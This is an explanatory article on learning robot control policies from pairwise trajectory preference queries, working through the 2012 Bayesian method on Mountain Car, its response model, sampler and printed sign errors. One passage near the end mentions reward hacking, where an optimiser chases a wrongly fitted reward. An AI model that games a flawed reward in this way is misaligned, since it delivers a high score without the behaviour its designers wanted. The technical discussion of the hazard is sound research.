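# Trajectory preference queries: teaching a policy by comparing pairs of short behaviours

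## What is a trajectory preference query, and why teach this way?

In a trajectory preference query (TPQ), a learning program shows an expert two short simulated runs of a machine from the same starting situation, and the expert picks the one closer to the behaviour they want. Each answer is a single bit. The program tries to work out a complete rule for controlling the machine from a series of these answers, without the expert operating the machine or grading it.

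Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli defined the trajectory preference query in their 2012 paper *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. The paper belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act over many steps. They also argued that a learner has to choose its queries actively, based on earlier answers, because there is no natural distribution to draw them from.

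### The vocabulary, on a car in a valley

Mountain Car, one of the four benchmark problems in the 2012 paper, is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the driver must back up the left slope and use the speed from rolling down to climb the right one, repeating this if necessary.

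The *state* s is the description of the situation at one moment, here the car's position x and velocity v. An *action* a is what the controller can do in that moment. Wilson and colleagues allowed two, accelerating left and accelerating right. The *transition dynamics* T(s, a, s′) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a standard open-source version of the problem, the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, nothing is left to chance, and one step works like this:

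v′ = v ± 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3x), then x′ = x + v′

The engine contributes the 0.001, which is positive for a push to the right. The slope contributes up to 0.0025, so on the steepest ground gravity is 2.5 times as strong as the engine. Positions run from −1.2 to 0.6, with the valley floor near −0.52 and the flag at 0.5.

A *reward* is a number given at each step to measure how well the attempt is going. This version gives −1 for every step before the flag, so a faster escape earns a higher total. It cuts an attempt off after 200 steps, a limit called the task's *horizon*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward.

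A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Wilson and colleagues wrote theirs as a list of numbers, the parameters θ. For the car, the policy computes eight features φ(s) from the state (position, velocity, and various powers and products of the two) and keeps one weight per feature for each action, which makes 16 parameters. The weighted sums become probabilities through the formula

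π_θ(a | s) = exp(φ(s)·θ_a) / Σ_b exp(φ(s)·θ_b)

so the action with the larger sum is the likelier one, though seldom a certainty.

Running a policy for K steps produces a *trajectory*, ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, a_{K−1}, s_K). Its probability is the product, over the K steps, of the chance that the policy picks the action and the chance that the dynamics then produce the next state:

P(ξ | θ, s₀) = ∏ π_θ(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}) · T(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t), for t = 1 to K

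The policy is random, so two runs from the same state can differ. An expert who compares two trajectories is therefore comparing samples of behaviour, and learns only indirectly about the policies that produced them.

### One query, from start state to answer

Formally, a TPQ is a pair of trajectories (ξᵢ, ξⱼ), each K steps long, that start from the same state s. The expert answers y = 1 if they prefer ξᵢ and y = 0 if they prefer ξⱼ. They cannot call a tie or say how much better one trajectory is. The pair and the answer form one training example.

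K is usually far smaller than the horizon. Wilson and colleagues used K = 10 for the car. For a simulated bicycle that the rider had to keep upright for 30,000 steps, they used K = 300, which is a few seconds of riding because the simulator's time steps are short.

Here is one query worked through with the Farama equations. Take a start state in mid-swing: the car is at x = −0.6, a little to the left of the valley floor, and rolling left at v = −0.02. The learner has two candidate policies. In this state one of them pushes left and goes on pushing left, while the other pushes right throughout. Ten steps of each give:

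| Step | Run A (left): position | Run A: velocity | Run B (right): position | Run B: velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.600 | −0.020 | −0.600 | −0.020 |
| 5 | −0.704 | −0.021 | −0.674 | −0.011 |
| 10 | −0.800 | −0.018 | −0.697 | 0.000 |

Run A is better, even though run B ends about a tenth of a unit nearer the flag. In run B the engine has slowed the car almost to a stop, low on the left slope. In run A the car is higher up and still climbing, so it will have more speed when it comes back down. Suppose the expert has in mind a simple rocking strategy of pushing whichever way the car is already moving. From this start state that strategy produces exactly run A, so the expert answers A.

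The learner receives that one letter and no explanation. It has to turn the letter into a belief about the *target policy* θ*, the behaviour that the expert has in mind and that the learner cannot observe. Wilson and colleagues did this in the Bayesian way. The learner starts from a *prior* P(θ), a probability distribution over policies that holds before any answer arrives. Theirs was a bell curve around zero for each parameter, which makes moderate weights more plausible than extreme ones. After a set D of queries and answers, the learner holds a *posterior*:

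P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ)

A policy gains probability in proportion to how likely the expert's answers would be if that policy were the target. Suppose only two targets were possible, "rock the car" and "always push right", with even odds between them. If an expert with the rocking target would choose run A nine times in ten, and an expert with the other target only once in ten, then the answer A moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of rocking. These rates are invented; in practice, a response model supplies them and allows for expert error. With 16 continuous parameters, the possible policies can't be listed and scored one by one, but the same principle applies.

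### Why ask for comparisons at all?

Wilson and colleagues' reason for teaching this way was that people can often recognise good control when they cannot produce it. Complex robots and simulated characters are hard to steer by hand, yet someone watching may see at once that one attempt is closer to what they want. Other groups started from the same observation. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, pointed to swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate what one robot should do, but can still rank the behaviours the robots show. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, were thinking of robots with many joints and very non-human bodies.

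How much easier a comparison is depends on the alternative. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) sorted the options by what they require from the expert and the algorithm.

A demonstration demands the most skill, because the teacher has to choose left or right at every step until the car is out. The learner can then copy the choices (imitation learning) or infer a reward function that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the demonstrations are optimal. According to the survey, the learner also cannot improve on what it was shown, because every trajectory comes from the expert and the learner gets no feedback on any other behaviour.

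An expert who gives numerical scores doesn't have to do the driving but does need a scale. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues gave the example of a medical study whose designers had to put a number on the death of a patient and chose −60. Death is clearly worse than the other outcomes, but the 60 is arbitrary, and the learned treatment may depend on it. In principle, scores carry more information than one-bit comparisons, because they show how far apart items are as well as how they rank. Wirth and colleagues doubted whether experts can convey that extra information reliably. The evidence from actual raters is modest but also favours comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people to give in some domains, and equally useful for learning.

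An expert can also compare single actions. For example, the expert could be asked whether it is better to push the car left or right when it is at x = −0.6 and rolling left. This suits the algorithm very well, because a policy that takes the preferred action in every state is the best policy. However, the expert has to foresee every later swing of the car to answer correctly.

Comparing trajectories shifts work from the expert back to the algorithm. The expert watches two runs and picks the one they prefer. The learner must then work out which of the ten actions in a run led to that preference, a problem called temporal credit assignment. Wirth and colleagues judged this kind of comparison "arguably the least demanding" form of feedback for the expert, and it was the most widely used in the work they surveyed.

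Their reason, though, was that the expert can see the outcome of a full trajectory, and ten steps of Mountain Car are too few to show one. Neither run in the example gets near the flag, and the correct answer is the run that ends farther from it. An expert who did not already understand rocking would probably have picked B. So a short query keeps some of the burden of an action comparison. The survey notes that an action comparison is formally a trajectory comparison cut down to one state and one action. K can be read as setting where a query falls between an action comparison and a full trajectory comparison, since a smaller K gives the expert less to watch and requires them to know more.

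### Shorter questions than before

The two papers closest to the 2012 method are from 2011. Both relied on long runs, but only one involved asking an expert questions.

In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues learned from computer-generated preferences between actions. In each sampled state, their program tried every available action, followed the current policy from there, and added up the reward. It repeated this to get an average for each action, and recorded a preference wherever one action beat another by a statistically significant margin. These simulated runs could last 1,000 steps on Mountain Car and 1,500 on a pendulum-balancing task. Long runs only took more computer time, but the procedure needs a known reward function, which a designer may be unable to write.

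In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag have the expert give feedback during learning. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the learner fits a scoring function to the ranking, and the robot uses that function to look for a better policy to demonstrate. The learner describes each policy by the fraction of time the robot spends in each of its typical combinations of sensor readings and motor commands. These fractions are not very informative unless the run is long. In a maze experiment that used a fixed rule in place of the expert, each demonstration lasted up to 2,000 steps, and the robot reached its goal after 39 demonstrations on average.

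Wilson and colleagues criticised this design for making the expert express preferences over approximate state-visitation densities and know the expected performance of the policies. That is somewhat harsh, because the time fractions are the learner's internal description and, by Akrour and colleagues' account, the expert only has to judge which of two behaviours is better able to reach the goal. The complaint about length is more justified. Akrour and colleagues partly concede it in the closing remarks of their 2011 paper, where they suggest that an expert may like or dislike a fragment of a run rather than the whole.

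The 2012 paper states the belief that fragments are easier to judge, but offers no evidence from people. The expert in its experiments was a program that compared runs with a target policy. Five years later, Christiano and colleagues provided better support. They showed human raters clips of one to two seconds and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time.

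### What the method takes for granted

The learner needs a simulator that accepts any start state, any policy and any K, and returns a sampled trajectory. In the Farama version, an ordinary attempt begins with the car at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, so the mid-swing query above requires placing the car at a chosen position with a chosen velocity, twice. This is easy on a computer but may be impossible with a physical robot. For swarms, Akrour and colleagues set out to avoid simulators altogether, because the computation required grows faster than the swarm and manufacturing differences between robots make the results inaccurate. Christiano and colleagues used a very similar query without resetting to an arbitrary state. Their clips generally begin in different states, which they acknowledged makes an answer harder to interpret.

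The method also assumes a parametric policy. The expert's answers can only select a value of θ within the family the designer chose, so if no setting of the 16 weights rocks the car properly, more questions will not help. Wirth and colleagues counted the policy family as domain knowledge that someone has to supply, but noted that good families are known for many problems, including in robotics.

The method also implicitly assumes that the expert has a target policy. This is harmless for the car but doubtful for a swarm, where the designer wants a result from the whole group and, as Akrour and colleagues observed, usually does not know what behaviour of the single robot would produce it. Such an expert could still rank outcomes, but it is less clear whether they could say which of two ten-step fragments is closer to a behaviour they have never pictured.

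Finally, the learner has no access to reward. Wilson and colleagues used Mountain Car's reward function to measure how good the learned policies were, but they did not give it to the learner. Beyond the prior, its only information about what the expert wanted came from the answers, at one bit per answer. The main burden of the method is therefore the number of questions, which is why the choice of each question could matter so much.

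## What does one answer tell the learner about the target policy?

To update its beliefs after an answer, the learner needs to know how probable that answer would be under each candidate target. Wilson and colleagues calculated this probability with a *response model*. The model mainly assumes that the expert prefers the trajectory that looks more like what the target policy would have done from the same start state. It also quantifies this similarity and allows for mistakes by the expert.

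### From resemblance to probability

The model starts with a distance between two trajectories. At each time step it takes how far apart the states are and how far apart the actions are, and it adds everything up:

f(ξ, ξ′) = Σ_t ( ‖s_t − s′_t‖ + ‖a_t − a′_t‖ )

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Wilson and colleagues chose this version because it is simple, and noted that a more sophisticated comparison could easily replace it.

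In the two ten-step Mountain Car runs from x = −0.6, one pushing left throughout and the other pushing right, the states drift apart slowly and their differences add up to about 0.44. The actions differ at every step, but how much they add to the total depends on how the designer encodes them. If left is −1 and right is +1, the ten actions contribute 20, for a total of about 20.44. If the actions are written as accelerations, −0.001 and +0.001, they contribute 0.02, for a total of about 0.46. The 2012 definition only requires real-valued vectors, so it permits both encodings.

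The target policy is random, so there is no single run to compare a shown trajectory with. The model uses an average instead:

d(ξ, θ) = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) ]

Here ξ* stands for the K-step trajectories that policy θ produces from the start state of ξ. To estimate d, the learner runs θ from that state many times and averages the distances from ξ to those runs. Even a trajectory that θ produced will usually have a d above zero, because θ's runs differ. This is not a problem, because the model uses only the difference d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ), which is positive when the first trajectory is closer to the target.

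Finally, the expert can err. In the model, the expert prefers the first trajectory whenever the difference exceeds a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This gives

P(expert prefers ξ₁ | θ) = Φ( (d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Φ is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.84 at z = 1 and 0.98 at z = 2. So the expert guesses when the two runs are equally far from the target, and rarely errs when one is much closer.

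This form of noise comes from *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005), which presents a method for ranking items by a hidden value. Chu and Ghahramani add separate noise to each of the two items, which doubles the variance of the difference, so their formula divides by √2·σ. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues include the √2 in their version of the 2012 formula, which is harmless because it only rescales σ. But they also swap the two distances, putting d(ξ₁, θ) − d(ξ₂, θ) inside Φ. As printed, the formula would make the expert favour the trajectory that resembles the target less. This must be a slip, because they introduce the formula by explaining that the likelihood is high when a policy's runs are close to the preferred trajectory.

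How often the expert errs at a given σ depends on the units. Wilson and colleagues set σ = 1 in all their experiments. Suppose the target always pushes left, so the leftward run is at distance zero from it. If the actions are ±1, the rightward run is 20.44 away and the expert essentially never errs. If the actions are ±0.001, the rightward run is 0.46 away. The expert then answers the same query correctly with probability Φ(0.46) ≈ 0.68, and so errs about one time in three.

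Trajectory length has a similar effect, because f is a sum over steps and not an average. If one trajectory is closer to the target by 0.05 per step, the difference is about 0.5 over ten steps, and the probability of a right answer under the model is 69%. Over the bicycle's 300 steps the difference is 15, and the probability of a wrong answer is practically zero. People may not judge by this kind of distance at all.

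### One answer and two candidate policies

Suppose the learner is considering only two policies, A and B, and thinks them equally likely. It shows the expert a pair of trajectories with these distances, and σ = 1:

| Candidate target | Distance to first trajectory | Distance to second | Difference | P(first preferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.933 |
| Policy B | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.159 |

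The expert prefers the first trajectory. The learner's belief in A becomes

0.5 × 0.933 / (0.5 × 0.933 + 0.5 × 0.159) ≈ 0.855

If the expert had preferred the second trajectory, the probability of that answer would have been 0.067 under A and 0.841 under B, and belief in A would have dropped to 0.074. Settling an even choice between two policies takes one bit of information. This query supplies about half a bit, averaged over the two possible answers, mainly because the expert may be wrong. If the expert again preferred the first trajectory in a second query with the same distances, belief in A would rise to 0.972.

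The learner gains much less information from a noisier expert's answer. At σ = 5, the two probabilities would be 0.618 and 0.421, and the learner's belief in A would rise only to 0.595.

A policy C at distance 0.6 from the first trajectory and 2.1 from the second gives the first trajectory the same 0.933 chance of winning as A does. No answer to this query can shift the odds between A and C, even if the two trajectories look very different and A and C behave very differently in other states. To separate two candidate policies, the learner needs a query on which they predict different answers. Active selection methods look for such queries.

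Neither A nor B needs to have produced the trajectories being compared. The model assigns every policy a probability for every answer, so each answer is evidence about all the candidates at once. Wirth and colleagues describe an approach by Busa-Fekete and co-workers that ranks policies by how often their trajectories win. This approach needs no distance function, but each answer is evidence only about the two policies that generated the trajectories. The learner must therefore ask new questions for each new pair of policies, and the number of questions becomes large.

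### Many answers

With more answers the probabilities multiply, on the assumption that the expert's errors are independent:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ Φ(z)^y · (1 − Φ(z))^(1−y), with z = (d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)) / σ

The product runs over all the queries in D. Because of the exponents, each query contributes Φ(z) if the expert preferred the first trajectory (y = 1) and 1 − Φ(z) if they preferred the second (y = 0). Since Φ(z) never reaches 0 or 1, no single answer can rule out a policy, and the right policy can remain a candidate after a few mistaken answers. In the experiments, the prior's bell curves had a variance of 2.

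To turn the right-hand side into probabilities, the learner would have to divide it by its total over all policies. That total is a sum of two numbers when there are two candidates, but with continuous parameters it is an integral over 16 dimensions for the car and 100 for the bicycle. A grid with only ten values per parameter would have 10¹⁶ points for the car.

This integral has no simple closed form because θ affects z through several steps. The parameters θ set the action probabilities, which together with the dynamics determine which trajectories occur, and d is an average over those trajectories. For most simulators, nobody can write that average as a formula in θ, so the learner can only estimate it by running the policy.

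Chu and Ghahramani had an easier problem because their unknowns, the hidden values of the items, enter z directly. They proved that finding the most probable values is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck on a false peak, and they approximated the posterior by a Gaussian centred on those values. A posterior over policies isn't guaranteed to have a single peak, and Wilson and colleagues report that pairs of policies sampled from theirs often came from different peaks.

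For the car, the answers also give no information about some directions in weight space. Adding the same eight numbers to the weights for "left" and to the weights for "right" leaves every action probability unchanged. The car behaves identically under the old and new weights, so no answer can distinguish them, and only the prior makes one more probable than the other.

### Sampling with a rolling ball

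Wilson and colleagues therefore represented the posterior by a large set of sampled policies. If a region of parameter space holds a fifth of the probability, about a fifth of the samples should fall there. They drew the samples with *Hybrid Monte Carlo*, a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm. Such algorithms move through parameter space, using an acceptance rule to ensure that in the long run they visit each region in proportion to its probability. The rule only compares the posterior at two points, so the total, which nobody can compute, cancels out.

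A walk with purely random steps does badly in 16 dimensions, let alone 100. Once it has reached a good region, most large steps lead out of it again, and small steps take a long time to get anywhere. Hybrid Monte Carlo uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves that still end in plausible places. Picture the negative logarithm of the posterior as a landscape, with probable policies in the valleys, and the current policy as a ball on it. One round goes like this:

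1. Give the ball a push in a random direction, which means drawing a random momentum for every parameter.
2. Let it roll for a fixed number of short steps. In each step the slope changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the parameters.
3. Compare the total energy, height plus energy of motion, before and after. If it has not risen, accept the new policy. If it has risen by Δ, accept with probability exp(−Δ), and otherwise count the old policy a second time.

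A ball that rolled perfectly smoothly would conserve energy, and the algorithm would accept every move. Step 3 corrects for the error that comes from rolling in short straight pieces. (In the 2012 paper "energy" means the log posterior itself, which is the height of this landscape with the sign reversed. That is why the method there looks for the sample with the highest energy.)

Rolling the ball requires the slope of the log posterior in every parameter, at every short step.

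### The gradient, and a sign to correct

The slope has a part from the prior and a part from each answer. With mean 0 and variance 2, the prior contributes −θᵢ/2 for parameter θᵢ, a steady pull towards zero. An answer in favour of the first trajectory contributes

∂ log Φ(z) / ∂θᵢ = [ N(z) / Φ(z) ] · (1/σ) · [ ∂d(ξ₂, θ)/∂θᵢ − ∂d(ξ₁, θ)/∂θᵢ ]

where N(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For an answer in favour of the second trajectory, −N(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) takes the place of N(z)/Φ(z).

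The factor N(z)/Φ(z) scales the pull of an answer. In the two-policy example, it is 0.14 at policy A, which predicted the answer well, and 1.53 at policy B, which did not. Apart from the distance terms, the answer therefore pulls about eleven times as hard on a ball at B as on one at A.

That leaves the derivative of d. Written out, the expected distance is

d(ξ, θ) = ∫ f(ξ, ξ*) P(ξ* | θ) dξ*

The distance f compares two given trajectories and does not involve θ. Only the probability P does, so the derivative applies to P alone. The derivative of a logarithm is ∂ log P = ∂P / P, which means that ∂P can be replaced by P · ∂ log P:

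∂d/∂θᵢ = ∫ f(ξ, ξ*) · ∂P(ξ* | θ)/∂θᵢ dξ* = ∫ f(ξ, ξ*) · P(ξ* | θ) · ∂ log P(ξ* | θ)/∂θᵢ dξ*

The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out. What remains is an average that the learner can estimate by simulation:

∂d/∂θᵢ = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) · Σ_k ∂ log π_θ(a_k | s_k)/∂θᵢ ], for k = 0 to K − 1

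The learner runs policy θ from the start state N times, multiplies each run's distance from ξ by that run's sum of derivatives, and averages the results. For the policies in the 2012 experiments, each step's derivative with respect to the weights for action b is φ(s) times (1 − π_θ(b | s)) if the policy took action b, and φ(s) times −π_θ(b | s) if it took another action.

Wilson and colleagues put a minus sign in front of this integral and keep it in the simulation estimate. The minus sign doesn't follow from the definition of d, and it doesn't cancel against anything, because the signs in the line before it, for log Φ(z), are already correct. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives the same estimator for a general function f, with a plus sign.

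A one-step example confirms that the minus sign printed in the estimator should be a plus. Let a policy push left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let the shown trajectory be a single push to the left. The distance is 0 if the policy also pushes left and 1 if it pushes right. The expected distance is therefore d = 1 − p, and its slope with respect to θ is −p(1 − p), or −0.25 at p = 0.5, so a policy that pushes left more often is closer to the trajectory. In the estimator, only runs that push right have a nonzero distance. They occur with probability 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p, so the average is −p(1 − p), which matches the slope. The printed minus would give +0.25 at p = 0.5, wrongly implying that pushing left more often takes the policy farther from a leftward trajectory.

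In the sampler, the wrong sign would roll the ball towards policies that fit the answers worse. The acceptance rule depends on the posterior and not on the slope, so it would reject many of these moves, and the probable result would be a very slow sampler rather than wrong beliefs. Since the 2012 method did learn good policies on all four benchmarks, the mistake is probably only in the printed formula. (There is another small slip nearby. The paper gives Φ a variance of σ² in a formula that has already divided by σ. With σ = 1 this changes nothing.)

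### How noisy the estimate is

This estimator obtains the slope in all 16 or 100 parameters from the same runs. The obvious alternative is to change each parameter slightly in turn and simulate again, which *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) describes as far too inefficient for most problems. Both trajectories in a TPQ begin in the same state, so one batch of runs can also be used for both distances.

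The estimate is right on average, but any single batch can be far off. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that, for rewards, similar initial states can lead to very different totals because of contacts, sensor noise or exploratory actions. A standard remedy is to subtract a constant from f, which leaves the average unchanged and can reduce the scatter considerably. The TPQ model gets some of this reduction without that step because it needs only the difference between two distances to the same simulated run, so whatever the two distances have in common cancels.

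Another way to reduce the noise is to leave out the distance that built up before each action, since an action cannot affect anything that happened before it. For example, the derivative for the action at step 200 need not be multiplied by the distance from steps 1 to 199. The printed estimator multiplies every action's derivative by the whole distance. This hardly matters for ten-step queries, but it adds a lot of avoidable noise over the bicycle's 300 steps.

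Wilson and colleagues do not report how many runs they used per estimate. With 50 answers, 100 runs per answer and ten steps per run, a single gradient would take 50,000 simulated steps, and the ball needs a new gradient every time it moves. The acceptance rule also uses simulated averages. Because Φ is curved, putting a noisy average into it gives a slightly wrong probability even when the average is unbiased. The samples therefore follow the posterior only approximately, and the 2012 paper contains no analysis of the size of the error.

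### Picking one policy

The learner ends with a large set of samples and has to choose one policy to drive the car. Wilson and colleagues took the sample with the highest value of P(D | θ) P(θ). They called this the MAP (*maximum a posteriori*) policy, meaning the most probable setting given the answers. They also mentioned Bayesian averaging, in which all the samples would contribute to the final policy in proportion to their probability.

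The chosen MAP policy is the best one the sampler visited, so it could be some way from the true maximum. In many dimensions, samples rarely land close to the peak. If the posterior were bell-shaped, the best of a thousand independent samples would typically fall about 2 units of log probability below the peak for the car's 16 parameters, and about 31 units below it for the bicycle's 100. This may not hurt performance, since many parameter settings produce nearly the same behaviour.

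Picking one sample also discards information about the learner's uncertainty. After the single answer in the two-policy example, the learner would drive with policy A despite the 14.5% chance that the expert wanted B. While questions remain, the learner can still use the other samples to choose the next query.

### Learning the policy or learning a reward

Most later work takes a different route from answers to behaviour. The learner first fits a reward function that would explain the expert's choices, and then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on that reward. Christiano and colleagues did this with a neural network as the reward function. In such a model the probability that the expert prefers the first trajectory is

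exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the fitted rewards along the two trajectories. The expert's errors have roughly the same form as before, but the explanation of the preference has changed. The expert now picks the trajectory with more reward in it, whether or not it resembles anything they had in mind.

The two explanations can make different predictions about the same query. Mountain Car's own reward only penalises time, so both ten-step runs total −10, and an expert who judged by that reward would have no reason to prefer either. An expert with the rocking strategy as a target would choose the leftward run, as the distance model predicts. A reward learner can also account for that answer, but only by fitting a different reward, such as one for height and speed in the middle of a swing.

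A fitted reward is more versatile than a policy because it can score new trajectories without further questions. Wirth and colleagues add that a reward on states and actions is easy to transfer between domains, because it does not depend on the dynamics. If the car gets a stronger engine, it no longer needs to rock, but a reward for reaching the flag still describes the task. Optimising a reward can also lead to better behaviour than the expert had pictured. The 2012 model cannot recognise such an improvement, since it judges a run by its distance from the target policy and so treats a faster escape from the valley as worse.

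The reward route is weak at its second step, where the optimiser searches for the behaviour that the fitted reward scores highest, even if that score is high only because the fit is wrong. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues cite this vulnerability to mis-specification and reward hacking as a reason to learn from the comparisons directly. Direct inference avoids that failure, but it still depends on its own assumption about what makes one trajectory closer to the target.

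Later direct methods changed that assumption and removed the need to simulate. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces distance with likelihood, so there are no units to choose. It multiplies the policy's probabilities for the actions in each trajectory, and the probability of preferring one trajectory to the other depends on the ratio of the two products. But a trajectory can have a low likelihood even when it is close to one the policy would produce. If a policy pushes left with probability 0.99, a single push to the right makes a run 99 times less likely, even if the car ends up in almost the same place.

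The expected distance has the opposite fault. Suppose a target policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If the distance depends only on position, a path straight into the obstacle, midway between the two, has the same average distance to the policy's runs as the good paths do. A likelihood model would give that path a low likelihood because the policy never takes it.

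*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) also uses a distance but measures it differently. At each state in a recorded trajectory, the method compares the recorded action with the action the policy would take, then averages over the steps. The paper criticises the 2012 method for needing two trajectories from the same initial state and fresh runs of the policy during training, which makes it hard to use data already collected. This is broadly fair. The 2012 response model works whichever policies produced the shown trajectories, but it requires restarting the simulator in their common start state and running each candidate policy from there, and recorded trajectories seldom share a start state.

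Their experiments are a useful comparison of direct learning with the two-step route, on 100 to 500 human judgements per task. The scores put a random policy at 0 and an expert policy at 100:

| Tasks | Direct method | Better of two reward-model methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six simulated walking and running tasks | 78.8 | 67.8 |
| Two tasks with a robotic hand and a pen | 75.7 | 48.0 |
| Two kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 51.0 | 44.1 |

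The direct method did better on average, most clearly for the hand, whose 24-dimensional actions are the most complex. But on three of the six walking and running tasks, one of the reward-model methods did slightly better. Both reward-model methods used the same reward model, with different algorithms to optimise it, so the results are weaker evidence about reward learning in general. The direct method also depends on a learned stand-in for the expert. An and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two trajectories people would prefer, used it to label many more pairs, and trained the policy on those labels. But this network compares whole trajectories and never has to assign a reward to a single step.

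## What is high-dimensional and continuous, the query or the answer?

The query is high-dimensional and continuous. The answer to a trajectory preference query (TPQ) has two possible values, whatever the task. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difficulty of choosing queries to the "high dimensional continuous space of TPQs", in which every point is a start state together with two trajectories.

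The word "response" makes it easy to confuse the query with the answer. In the 2012 paper it means the expert's answer, but in ordinary engineering language it could also mean the behaviour a machine shows from a given start state, and a machine can show many behaviours. The learner tries to infer a third thing from the answers, a policy, which for Mountain Car is a point in a space with 16 continuous dimensions. It searches a large space of queries to narrow down a large space of policies, and each answer provides one bit.

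Other kinds of feedback divide the complexity differently between query and answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all feedback as a choice from a set of options, which are the two trajectories shown in a comparison and all the trajectories the person could have produced in a demonstration. Ijju (2023), in *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying*, adds that a learner asking for a demonstration only has to supply a start state, so the complexity is in the reply. On Mountain Car, a request for a ten-step demonstration consists of two numbers, and the reply is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of left and right pushes, which could carry up to ten bits. A TPQ from the same start state also has to specify two ten-step runs, and its answer carries one bit.

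Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that the rug is bad but nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same path also shows that the goal is good, because the person could have gone somewhere else. But to learn this, the robot has to assume which other paths the person had in mind, and it may be wrong. It doesn't have to assume this in a comparison, because it chose the alternatives itself.

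### Counting the numbers in a query

Suppose that a state takes n numbers to describe and an action takes m. The shared start state accounts for n numbers. Each of the two trajectories then adds K actions and K further states, so the whole query takes

n + 2K(n + m)

For Mountain Car, with n = 2, m = 1 and K = 10, this gives 62. Acrobot is a two-link robot that has to swing itself up into a handstand by applying torque at its hip. It has four state variables and one action variable, which gives 104 at K = 10. The bicycle has four state variables and two action variables (the torque on the handlebars and the rider's shift in the saddle), and its longer runs of K = 300 bring the total to 3,604. Wilson and colleagues don't give these counts, which are simple arithmetic on their task descriptions. (Their fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, comes to either 104 or 204, because the paper gives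 K as 10 in the text and as 20 under the graphs.)

These totals overstate how varied the queries are. In the Farama version of Mountain Car, the previous state and the push determine each state exactly. Once the learner has fixed a start state, it can only choose between two pushes at each of ten steps, which allows 1,024 runs and 523,776 different pairs of runs. The 62 numbers therefore reduce to two continuous numbers for the start state and twenty choices between left and right. If the engine's force were adjustable, each push would be continuous too, and a query would have 2 + 20 = 22 continuous dimensions. Random dynamics would add more, since the same pushes could then lead to different states.

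The runs also stay close together. In the mid-swing example, the run with ten pushes to the left and the run with ten pushes to the right end about a tenth of a unit apart. The other 1,022 runs end between those two positions, in a band covering about 6% of the track.

Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove a similar result for machines with continuous actions. Under certain conditions, the states that a learning agent attains lie on a surface whose dimension is at most proportional to the number of action variables, however many variables describe the state. Estimates on four simulated robots agreed with this limit. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, a fixed start state and a very wide two-layer network trained by gradient steps. It also concerns single states, so it does not give a dimension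 for the space of TPQs. But it supports the idea that the number of variables in a state is a poor guide to how many different things the machine can do.

The 2012 learner produces both trajectories in a query by running policies, so it can describe the query more briefly with a start state and two sets of policy parameters. This takes 2 + 2 × 16 = 34 numbers for the car and 4 + 2 × 100 = 204 for the bicycle. Because the policies are random, these numbers determine only how probable each pair of trajectories is.

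| Task | Numbers in start state and full trajectories | Numbers in start state and two policies | Possible runs from one start state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 62 | 34 | 1,024 |
| Acrobot | 104 | 28 | 59,049 |
| Bicycle | 3,604 | 204 | about 5 × 10²⁰⁹ |

The last column assumes that nothing in the dynamics is left to chance.

### Why a grid does not work

The space of queries is too large to find the best one by scoring every point on a grid. With ten values for each of the car's 34 numbers, the grid has 10³⁴ points, and a computer that scored a million points per second would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years. It would then have to start again after the expert's answer, because the value of a query depends on what the learner already believes.

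Some of those points are duplicates. Only the differences between the "left" and "right" weights matter, so each policy needs just eight numbers and the query 18. That still leaves 10¹⁸ points, which would take about 32,000 years. Using three values per number would reduce the car's grid to a manageable 387 million points, but the grid would then contain only nine start states, and each weight difference could only be low, medium or high. Even a grid that coarse is too large for the bicycle, whose queries take 164 numbers after the same reduction, giving about 10⁷⁸ points.

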